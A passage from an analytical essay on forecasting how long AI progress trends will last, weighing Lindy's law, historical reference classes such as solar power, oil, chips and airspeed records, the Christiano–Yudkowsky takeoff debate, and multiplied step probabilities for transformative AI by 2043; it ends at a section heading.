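Alexander's companion essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to the wait for a new AI paradigm. Some sceptics believe that large language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people, and conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander replies that a new paradigm could come soon. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more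 years for an equally large advance, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

Alexander argues that the time between advances usually stays roughly constant because growing fields gain researchers as the remaining ideas become harder to find. AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He also expects companies to put a new idea to use quickly, since they already have the computing power. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. He therefore considers the nine years a useful upper bound.

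That is too strong, because Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have given the same median of nine years, but the next landmark was 34 years away. The rule gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long and sets no upper bound. Alexander also assumes that one advance of the right size would be enough. An idea as important as the transformer might arrive in 2029 and still not provide what AGI needs.

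One essay treats a 22% chance that scaling ends within two years as too small for sceptics to rely on, while the other treats a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years as large enough to worry about. These positions are consistent if the purpose is to decide whether to prepare for dangerous AI, but they don't support a confident forecast of continued progress.

### When the trend began

The rule uses only the trend's age, so the choice of starting date matters a great deal. The table applies the rule as of December 2026 to four possible starting dates. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its capabilities index to April 2024, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up since October 2025.

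| Counting from | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12% | about 2041 |
| 2019 | nearly 8 years | 20% | late 2034 |
| April 2024 | 2 years 8 months | 43% | August 2029 |
| October 2025 | 1 year 2 months | 63% | early 2028 |

These figures are consistent because each row concerns the end of a different trend. Counting from 2012 gives the chance that deep learning stops making progress, while counting from April 2024 gives the chance that the faster pace changes, after which progress could continue at another pace. An end to progress would also be a change of pace, so a change of pace should be more likely. If both figures are right, then within two years there is a 12% chance that progress ends and a 31% chance that it continues at a different pace.

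The rule doesn't indicate the direction of that change. The 43% covers both a further acceleration and a slowdown, so it isn't the probability that AI progress will soon slow down.

Alexander's own wording supports using the later dates, because he writes that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. If the AI trend last changed in April 2024, then in May 2026 the chance of another change within two years was 49%, more than twice his figure of 22%. His figure is better understood as the chance that scaling itself ends. A forecast that extends the recent doubling time depends on the recent pace, so it should use the shorter age, measured from the last change.

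For instance, if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a month of work in May 2027 and a year of work around August 2028. If we count the trend from April 2024, the pace has an 86% chance of lasting until the first date and a 62% chance of lasting until the second. The chances of reaching those levels are different, because growth could speed up and reach them early, or slow slightly and reach them a little late.

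Every noisy series seems to change pace now and then. A forecaster who measures a trend's age from its last change, and treats each small fluctuation as a new trend, will always find that the trend is young and likely to end soon. As with the starting date of a fit, it is safer to decide in advance how large a change must be to count as a new trend.

### Is this a random moment?

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott says he would not use his rule at a wedding, because guests come specifically to see a marriage begin. A guest who applied it one minute after the vows would estimate a 50% chance that the couple would separate within the next minute.

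Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, explain which special moments make the rule unreliable. They imagine a park ranger who leads a visitor to a geyser just as it shoots purple liquid, which happens once per eruption. The moment is special, but the visitor doesn't know whether the purple phase comes early or late, so the rule still applies. But if a tour bus takes visitors to see an eruption begin, they would see the first few minutes whether the geyser was going to shoot for an hour or for years, so they learn nothing from those minutes about its total duration.

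People start arguing about an AI trend when it becomes striking, not at a random moment, and that could be early or late in the trend's life. If people noticed trends only after the halfway point, a seven-year-old trend would have a 44% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life would be two years and four months. If they noticed trends only before the halfway point, it would have no chance of ending within two years, and the median would be 21 years. Without knowing how people come to notice trends, a forecaster can't tell whether the 22% estimate is too high or too low.

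Growing interest in AI progress is a reason to suspect that we are late in the trend. Gott's 1993 paper assumes that the reader is a random observer, which is the same as observing at a random moment only if the number of observers stays constant. If the number of people asking about AI progress instead doubles every year until the trend ends, most of them will ask near the end, and a randomly chosen one should estimate that the trend has a median of one year left. This assumption is as debatable as Gott's, but someone who knows nothing else has no obvious reason to prefer random moments to random observers.

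Trends that use up a finite resource raise a more concrete problem. Caves points out that the rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because the risk of death rises steeply with age. Ord shows that a longer past can still indicate a longer future, which is the Lindy effect, if the risk grows as a power of time, such as its square, and nobody knows how large it is to begin with. The effect disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does in old age.

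An exponential trend may become more likely to end the longer it continues. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the amount used each year is four times the total used in all previous years. If the risk of reaching a limit on money, power or chips rises in proportion to the amount of compute used, that risk also grows exponentially.

For such a trend, the rule certainly gives too much probability to very long durations. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years, by which time fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 10⁴⁴. Monton and Kierland accept that forecasters should rule out impossible durations. Doing so also changes the near-term forecast. If we are sure that the trend cannot last more than another 14 years, which would already mean six billion times as much compute, the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to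 33%. The median remaining duration falls from seven years to three and a half.

### Caves's objection and the replies

Even if this were a random moment, Gott's conclusion might not follow. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that if trends start at random times, half of all trends now running are in the first half of their lives. But that figure covers trends of all ages together. Once we know that a trend is seven years old, only other trends that reached seven years are relevant, and the share of those that reach fourteen depends on how long such trends tend to last.

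Suppose every trend lasts exactly eight years. Someone who observes trends at random moments will still find half of them less than halfway through. But every seven-year-old trend will end within a year, and Gott's rule gives that a probability of only 12.5%.

According to Caves, the rule holds at a known age only if a person believes beforehand that the number of trends with a total life of *T* falls in proportion to 1/*T*². There would then be twice as many trends lasting two to four years as lasting four to eight, twice as many lasting four to eight as lasting eight to sixteen, and so on. This pattern has no typical lifespan, so Caves concludes that the rule is a person's best bet only when they can identify no relevant time scale.

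To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

Gott replied that his rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected his 95% intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24. He also reported that of 44 plays running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 40 had closed by the time he wrote, all within the predicted limits. For world leaders, he reported that the intervals were right for 94.55% of the 312 cases he counted as decided.

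Both men can be right about the dogs, because forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still inaccurate in individual cases. Ord proves that if we used the rule once a year to estimate everyone's remaining life from their current age, exactly half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. This holds for any pattern of lifespans, even though the estimates for babies and old people would be absurd. Gott's successes with plays and leaders therefore show little about how accurately the rule forecasts a single case of known age, such as AI progress.

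Monton and Kierland defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances a greater age indicates a longer future. They agree that evidence about lifespans overrides the rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober says that a person without data should get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data is sometimes unavailable, and that a person may need a forecast in the meantime. They also argue that someone who doesn't know the time scales can reasonably apply that ignorance to the processes running now, which yields Gott's figures without the step Caves rejects. Gott similarly claims only that he doesn't know the time scale, not that none exists.

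They and Caves would all drop the rule once they had good information about how long similar things last. They disagree mainly over how often people lack that information. Even a little of it can change the forecast. In 1996, Gott's rule gave the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, a 10% chance of winning again by 2005, the year they did win. Caves notes that giving every team an equal chance each year would have put the chance at 26%.

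### A derivation without the random moment

Ord offers a better justification for applying the rule to AI. He assumes that a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year. Each year the trend survives is evidence that this chance is low, so its expected remaining life increases even though the chance itself has not changed. This reasoning is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run ends at the next trial.

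For example, suppose a trend's yearly chance of ending is either 50% or 5%, and a forecaster initially considers both equally likely. The estimated chance that the trend ends in its first year is then 27.5%. If the trend survives seven years, which would be very unlikely at 50% a year, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the true figure is 5%, and the estimated chance for the eighth year falls to about 5.5%.

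This version doesn't require anyone to observe the trend at a random moment, so worries about when people notice trends have less force against it. But in the example, the estimate can never fall below 5%, so after a while further survival hardly changes it. Ord finds that survival keeps changing the estimate only if the true risk could be arbitrarily close to zero, which is hard to believe of exponential growth in anything physical. The derivation also requires that the yearly risk not rise too quickly, so it doesn't answer the objection about finite resources.

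### How much the rule can support

Lindy's law is most useful against someone who is sure that a trend is about to end because its curve looks about to bend. If we count the trend from 2019, the rule gives an 11% chance that it will end within a year. To raise that to 90%, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 70 times as likely if the trend is about to end as if it isn't. If we count from April 2024, the evidence would still need to be 24 times as likely. The shape of METR's chart is far weaker evidence than that, because curves that level off fit it about as well as curves that never do.

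The same rule gives little support for confidence that growth will continue for a long time. The chance that the trend lasts ten more years is 44% if its start is dated to 2019 and 21% if its start is dated to April 2024. A sceptic could accept Alexander's default and still bet against AI reaching any level that is ten years away at the current pace.

The rule therefore gives a weak starting forecast to someone who knows only how old the trend is, and almost everyone in this debate knows more than that. Alexander himself notes that forecasters who model AI progress in detail expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. Data on how long similar trends have lasted would also replace the rule, because forecasters could check directly whether half of the trends that reach seven years go on to reach fourteen.

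## Choosing the past trends to compare with

Data on how long similar trends lasted would be more useful than Lindy's law, but a forecaster first has to decide which trends are similar. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates an easy case with an example from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A team that wants to know how long it will need to design a school curriculum can study the curriculum and its own members, or it can look up how long earlier teams took. Kahneman's own team, on which the example is based, expected to finish in about two years but took eight. When the team made that estimate, one member already knew that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years.

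The curriculum team could obviously be compared with other curriculum teams, but AI progress has no obvious comparison because it belongs to many classes at once. AI is a computing technology, an industry attracting enormous investment and a research field that has twice lost much of its funding. Some people would also class it with the evolution of the human species. The reference entry *inside outside view* notes that one year's Christmas shopping resembles the previous year's far more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. If one person forecasts the internet's effects from agriculture and another from television, both are taking the outside view, so the outside view cannot settle their disagreement.

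### Forecasters who expected a levelling-off

Alexander's examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* include solar power and birth rates. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. Editions after 2009 kept showing yearly installations levelling off. The agency calls its projections scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

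Assuming a constant growth rate would have given a much better forecast. Solar capacity had grown by nearly 40% a year since 2000, and extending that rate from 2009 gives 244 gigawatts in early 2017. It gives about 2,900 gigawatts for the end of 2024, when the actual total was roughly 2,000. Growth slowed a little, but much later and more gently than the agency projected.

A forecaster could have known in 2009 why solar power was likely to keep growing. Panels had been getting cheaper for decades, cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and larger factories then cut costs further. Solar supplied only about 0.1% of the world's electricity, so it still had many potential customers. Subsidies paid for much of the early growth, first in Germany and later in China, and their size was harder to foresee.

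The birth rates that the United Nations expected to level off are a less clear example. In South Korea, the average number of children per woman fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. At that pace it would have reached zero in 2034, so the decline had to slow eventually. In 2024 it rose to 0.75.

Ten years earlier, the same rule would have failed badly. South Korea's fertility rate fell from 1.48 in 2000 to 1.09 in 2005, and a straight line through those figures gives about 0.3 for 2015, when the actual rate was 1.24. Someone who predicted in 2005 that the decline would flatten would have been right for a decade.

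Nobody was trying to lower South Korea's birth rate year after year, so its decline has little in common with progress in a technology that companies are paying to improve. The example is better evidence that forecasters may be too quick to expect a return to normal than it is evidence of how long AI trends last.

### Trends that stopped inside trends that continued

People on the other side often cite airspeed records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological trends, finds that the record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it. Growth then jumped to 129 mph a year. The record was 2,070 mph by 1965, and at the faster pace it would have reached nearly 3,500 mph in 1976. Instead, an American SR-71 set a record of 2,193 mph in July 1976, which still stands.

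Each kind of engine improved until it approached its limits and a better one replaced it. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limits of the last kind, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next. By the late 1950s there was evidence for the economist's prediction. The first successful intercontinental missile test, in August 1957, showed that a rocket could carry a warhead at about 11,000 mph, so air forces had less reason to pay for faster bombers. Faster aircraft were physically possible. An experimental rocket plane, the X-15, reached 4,520 mph in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because it took off attached to another aircraft.

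Oil forecasts failed in the opposite direction. Hubbert's forecast for world production was far too early, but in 1956 he correctly predicted that American production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and had fallen by almost half by 2008, before fracking lifted it above the old peak. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that the world's conventional oil production would begin to decline within about ten years. The International Energy Agency later dated the peak in conventional crude to 2008, but total production in 2019 was more than a quarter higher than in 1998 because companies had turned to other sources. Campbell and Laherrère forecast conventional oil fairly well but underestimated what would replace it, and rising prices helped to pay for the replacements.

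Exponential forecasts of oil production would have failed, as peak-oil forecasts did. World production grew by roughly 7% a year in the decades before 1973, when it reached about 58 million barrels a day and an embargo raised prices sharply. Fifty more years of 7% growth would have brought it to 1,700 million barrels a day. Actual production in 2023 was about 96 million, so a forecast of no growth would have been much closer. The exponential trend ended because high prices made people use less oil, not because oil ran out.

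Computer chips are the closest comparison to AI. The clock speed of Intel's fastest processors (the number of steps they take per second) rose from 33 million in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 billion. But in 2004 it cancelled a planned version running at 4 billion, and twenty years later its fastest processors reached only about 6 billion.

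Engineers had been able to raise clock speeds because smaller transistors needed less voltage, which kept the heat manageable. Eventually they could not lower the voltage much further without too much current leaking through. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that on existing trends chips would within a few years give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Someone studying the mechanism could therefore have foreseen the end of the trend while clock speeds were still rising, though Intel's own plans show that it is harder to predict when a trend will reach a limit than to know that the limit exists.

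Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area, rose roughly a hundredfold on Nvidia's largest graphics chips between 2004 and 2022, doubling about every 2.7 years. But Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep density doubling as it had in the early 1970s. That means research effort grew by almost 7% a year, and the progress made per researcher halved about every ten years. Exponential growth in density depended on exponential growth in research effort, which a forecaster could have checked by asking whether chip sales would keep paying for more engineers.

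Each of these histories contains a trend that stopped and a broader or neighbouring one that kept going.

| Field | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Aircraft speed records, unbroken since 1976 | Delivery of weapons, by missile at 11,000 mph from 1957 |
| Oil | Conventional crude, which peaked in 2008 | Total production, which kept rising after 2008 |
| Chips | Clock speed, up about 1.6-fold in 20 years | Transistor density, up about a hundredfold in 18 years |

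A forecaster can therefore count the same history as a trend that continued or one that failed, depending on how broadly they define the trend. METR's time horizon is a broad measure, since any method that helps models complete longer tasks will raise it. It could keep growing even if one method, such as training larger models on more text, stopped helping. But someone who expects it to keep growing in that case needs a reason to think that another method will arrive in time.

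### How each side picks its examples

Both sides of the AI debate cite Moore's law. Armstrong and colleagues treat it as a trend that forecasters were right to extend without assuming a slowdown, while Axios uses it to show that exponential growth runs into physical limits. Both are right about part of the history, because transistor density and clock speed rose together for decades before clock speed stalled.

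A bigger problem is that people choose examples by their outcomes. Alexander collects premature forecasts of a slowdown, and sceptics collect technologies that stopped improving. Suppose a trend grows for exactly 20 years. Someone who predicts each year that it will end within twelve months will be wrong 19 times and right once, which adds 19 examples to a collection like Alexander's. But someone who predicts each year that it will last at least another ten years will be right only about half the time. The 19 failures are good evidence against predicting that a trend will end in any particular year, but weak evidence for extrapolating it for another ten years.

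### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length about which past cases to compare AI with. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate. Both men expected AI to transform the world but disagreed about how suddenly. Christiano predicted that world output, which currently doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from having little economic effect to overwhelming power without such an intermediate stage.

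Christiano argues that if many people are trying to build something valuable, someone will probably build a slightly worse version first, and that version will already be useful. Measures that many people work hard to improve should therefore change fairly smoothly. He expects jumps mainly where few people have been trying. His examples include chess programs, computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution.

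Yudkowsky's comparisons include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed large improvements. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for every useful improvement. Astral Codex Ten gives the chimpanzee comparison little weight because of this reply.

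His claim is about sudden jumps, and it doesn't imply that heavily optimised measures keep growing. Intel worked extremely hard on clock speed, which rose fairly smoothly until it stalled. Heavy investment makes a jump less likely because someone will usually have found the intermediate steps first, but it can't remove a physical limit, and faster progress may reach that limit sooner.

Yudkowsky objected that after a surprising advance, someone can always find a measure on which it looks gradual, even if nobody knew beforehand which measure mattered. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could name any measure he cared about, such as jobs or revenue, and Christiano would forecast smooth progress on that one too.

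Christiano and Yudkowsky tested the objection on the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successors were stronger. Christiano calculated that the best of them was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained roughly 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra computing power and possibly inflated ratings, he judged it to be about ten years ahead of schedule, more than he had first thought. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight, but Christiano pointed out that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, two years before the match.

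That is a valid answer to the charge, because both the measure and the trend line existed before the result. Christiano's explanation for the jump, that few people had been working on Go, is harder to assess. It may well be true, but explaining every surprise by low investment requires a measure of investment chosen beforehand.

Like Ge and colleagues, the writer Gwern Branwen thinks continued growth depends on new breakthroughs. In the discussion of the debate, he described progress as "stacked sigmoids", with each new method following its own S-curve, so we learn something each time growth continues, even if the trend line stays straight. This is a good description of airspeed and oil. It also means that a long straight trend has continued through several points where it could have stopped, though this doesn't guarantee that the next method is ready.

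Christiano and Yudkowsky would both extend current trends for the near future, so they struggled to find something to bet on. They eventually disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano initially put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had considered this at least four times as likely as Christiano had, so the result is real but limited evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. It shows that progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it was abrupt.

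### Reference class tennis

Astral Codex Ten describes much of the exchange as "reference class tennis", an old name for trading analogies. One person says that AI will develop slowly because computers did, and another answers that it will develop suddenly because nuclear bombs did. Both comparisons are reasonable, and someone who wants a particular answer can always find another comparison to support it.

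Yudkowsky had rejected this way of forecasting AI years earlier in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. If he had to choose a class of past events to compare with, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that expecting things to go on as before is far too conservative. He chose those two events because they were enormous changes, so he could hardly have reached any other conclusion from them.

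Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”* distinguishes such analogies from reference-class forecasting, which requires counting how often an event happened in similar situations. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a reference class by that standard, because Yudkowsky didn't count the inventions that arrived without a jump, and Christiano didn't count the well-funded inventions that arrived with one.

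### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attempted such a count. It examined 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a quantity was at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

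About 32% of the trends contained at least one such event, and on average a trend had a 0.1% chance of one each year. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

Some of the jumps had warning signs. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly far. By the time an aeroplane could cross the Atlantic, in 1919, aeroplanes had become about four times as fast as the ships. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have seen the jump in ocean-crossing speed coming, although past crossing records showed no sign of it. AI could produce a similar jump in economic measures if models become useful for a job only once they are reliable enough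 to do all of it.

The survey partly supports Christiano. Trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps of at least ten years on average, while all other trends had 0.7. This fits his view that people work hardest on what a product is for and pay less attention to its individual features. Neither of the two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy at recognising images, had a jump that large, though the earlier record for image recognition covered only two years. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Explosives had improved about fourfold for their weight over a thousand years. Then a crash programme that cost about $23 billion in 2018 money produced the first nuclear weapons, which were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

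One ship in the survey also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight. The *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only about 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, which also fits the earlier ships. Because the earlier data does not settle which curve to use, the ship can be counted as either an astonishing jump or a modest one.

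Changes in the growth rate matter more than single jumps to someone extending a trend. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the output of books in western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 soon after the invention of printing. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a sudden advance is a reason to expect faster growth afterwards, which favours fitting AI trends to data from recent years.

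The survey is much weaker evidence about how often trends stop, because AI Impacts was looking for sudden progress. It does include some long pauses. After the Great Pyramid, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. A sceptic would need an equally careful survey of such pauses.

### The AI winters

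AI's growth has been interrupted before. Funding and interest collapsed in two periods that historians call "AI winters" and usually date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Before the first, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut its support for the field. The second began when the market for specialised AI computers crashed. Both followed years of confident promises, so sceptics have good reason to include them in the comparison.

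The AI winters are weaker evidence that AI's abilities stop improving. The chess ratings that AI Impacts collected rose smoothly through the second winter, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, during that winter. Chess is only one skill, and other parts of AI may have suffered more, but the ratings show that performance can keep improving when funding collapses.

One reason is that chess programs kept getting faster chips, which buyers of ordinary computers were paying for. That protection is weaker today. If the computation available per dollar rises by 40% a year, a freeze in AI companies' spending would cut the annual growth of training compute from fivefold to 1.4-fold and lengthen its doubling time from about five months to about two years. Another winter could therefore slow progress more than the earlier ones did. But a sudden loss of funding is less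 likely now, because AI companies have revenue, which AI researchers in 1987 mostly lacked.

### Fixing the class before seeing the answer

The best protection against reference class tennis is to write down which cases count before looking at how they turned out. For AI, a forecaster might include every published measure of a commercial technology that had grown steadily for seven years, and then record how many kept the same pace for another two, five and ten. The rule for including cases should use only what people could have known at the end of the seven years. Farmer and Lafond did not meet this condition in their hindcasts, because they dropped 13 technologies that had not improved over their whole history.

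Counting only past trends that grew as fast as AI would leave almost no cases. Of the 53 technologies in those hindcasts, only five improved by more than about 13% a year, while METR's time horizon grows eightfold a year if it doubles every four months. A looser rule gives more cases, but their relevance is more doubtful, so it is better to use several reference classes and report the spread of results.

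A rough estimate of the chance that AI's growth breaks off within ten years depends on which past trends are used. AI has had two winters since the field's founding conference in 1956, and about 51 of those 70 years fell outside them. Two winters in 51 years of growth is a rate of about 4% a year, or 33% over ten years. Chips give a lower figure. Clock speed grew for 33 years from 1971 before it stalled, and density has grown for at least 51 years without stalling. One stall in a combined 84 years is a rate of 1.2% a year, or 11% over ten years. Lindy's law gives 59% if the AI trend is seven years old, the age Alexander uses.

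| Basis for the estimate | Chance of an ending within ten years |
|---|---|
| Two chip trends | 11% |
| AI's own history | 33% |
| Lindy's law for a seven-year-old trend | 59% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, since chip trends are famous partly because they lasted so long. It also rests on only one trend ending, so the true rate could be more than five times as high, which would raise the 11% to nearly 50%. The three figures also describe slightly different events, because a winter is a loss of funding and a stalled clock speed is a physical limit. The range of the three figures reflects the uncertainty better than any one of them, and it is compatible with both scepticism and extrapolation.

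The forecaster has to give more weight to past trends whose growth was funded in a similar way to AI's. Growing sales helped pay for further improvements in solar panels and transistor density. Buyers stopped paying for record aircraft speeds, and AI research before both winters depended on sponsors who expected more than they got. Solar and transistor density are the better comparisons if customers pay for most of AI's growth, but the winters deserve more weight if investors are paying for it in the hope of future customers.

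## Listing what must go right and multiplying the probabilities

Many sceptics list the separate things that have to go right for a trend to continue, estimate a probability for each, and multiply, rather than treating the trend as a single thing and counting how often past trends ended. Such arguments are conjunctive, meaning that everything on the list has to happen. They can make an outcome look unlikely even when every item looks likely.

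METR's time horizon, for example, was about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would take a little over seven more doublings. If each doubling has a 90% chance of arriving on schedule, the chance that seven in a row do so is 0.9⁷, or 48%. At 80% each, it is 21%, so all seven probably won't arrive on schedule even though each one is likely to.

The argument is strongest when the steps are separate achievements. Somebody had to invent the training method that produced reasoning models, and nothing guarantees that another will be ready when this one stops producing gains. A trend forecast also includes dates, so an advance that arrives two years late counts as a failure.

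### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues support this view with a theorem. They suppose that capability is the product of *k* components, each of which follows its own S-curve:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − *α*) × σ(*x* − 2*α*) × … × σ(*x* − *kα*).

Here *x* is time, σ is the logistic function, and the inflection points are *α* apart. Before the first inflection point, every component grows almost exponentially, so the product does too, at *k* times the rate of a single component. After the last one, the product is already at a quarter of its ceiling or more, and it levels off. In between, it roughly follows

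exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²).

Ge and colleagues describe this middle phase as exponential growth that gradually weakens. The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm, *k* − *x*/*α*, so it falls by one each time another component passes its inflection point. Suppose there are four components that would each double every 12 months on their own.

| Components still growing | Doubling time of the product |
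|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 0 | no further growth |

On a logarithmic chart, this curve bends downward throughout the middle phase. METR's doubling time has instead shortened, from 196 days over the whole record to 89 days since 2024, so the simple version of the theorem doesn't describe METR's chart.

The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data instead multiplies the base model's capability by one plus the contribution of reasoning. Reasoning therefore adds almost nothing until it takes off, then produces one burst of growth. Suppose that a new method of this kind arrives every two years and each one eventually multiplies capability by ten. Capability would then grow tenfold every two years on average, which would appear as a nearly straight, slightly wavy line on a logarithmic chart. The line would go flat after the last method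 was used up, and it would be impossible to predict this from the line's earlier shape.

This is a better version of the sceptics' argument, but the plateau still comes from assuming that there is a last method. The mathematics cannot show whether reasoning is the second method of two or the second of twenty. Ge and colleagues accept that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

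### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to list the steps. Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI who wrote his doctoral thesis on possible successors to the silicon transistor. They entered the paper in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

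The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI", set human cost at $25 an hour, and count it only if companies have deployed it on a large scale by 2043. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeed. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

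| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't | 90% | 0.7% |
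| War doesn't | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 0.4% |

The second step is on the list because people take 20 to 30 years to learn many skilled jobs. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred much faster than a human chef. If AI learned skilled work at that speed, an AGI invented in 2038 would still be in training in 2043. Developers would have to replace this slow practice with simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies learning at once.

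The third step lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Running that many on 2023 chips would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The cost therefore has to fall by a factor of about 100,000, and they expect better hardware to lower it by a factor of only 10 to 100. The rest would have to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain. They don't know how much it will need, so they give equal weight to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more.

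About ten of the 16 percentage points come from the lowest of these ten possibilities. Four other combinations of hardware and software in the grid cost exactly $25 an hour. The 16% excludes them, and including them would have raised it to about 26%. The final product would still be only 0.6%, but this shows how rough the inputs are.

A 0.4% chance that all ten steps go well works out to an average of about 58% per step. An average of 79% would raise the product to about 10%, and an even chance would require 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own figures and warn that 10% is hard to reach. If the two software steps are certain to succeed and all five possible derailments are certain to be avoided, the three remaining steps still give only 4.4%. If instead the robot and chip production steps are certain, the cost step has an 80% chance, and the other estimates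 are unchanged, the product is 7%.

They are more optimistic about 2100, for which the same list gives 41%, because a longer deadline removes the learning problem and leaves time to recover from a war or a depression. They present this as evidence that the method can produce high numbers. It does show that the short deadline partly explains the 0.4%, but if the method is biased toward low numbers, the 41% could be too low as well.

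### Which steps look different in 2026

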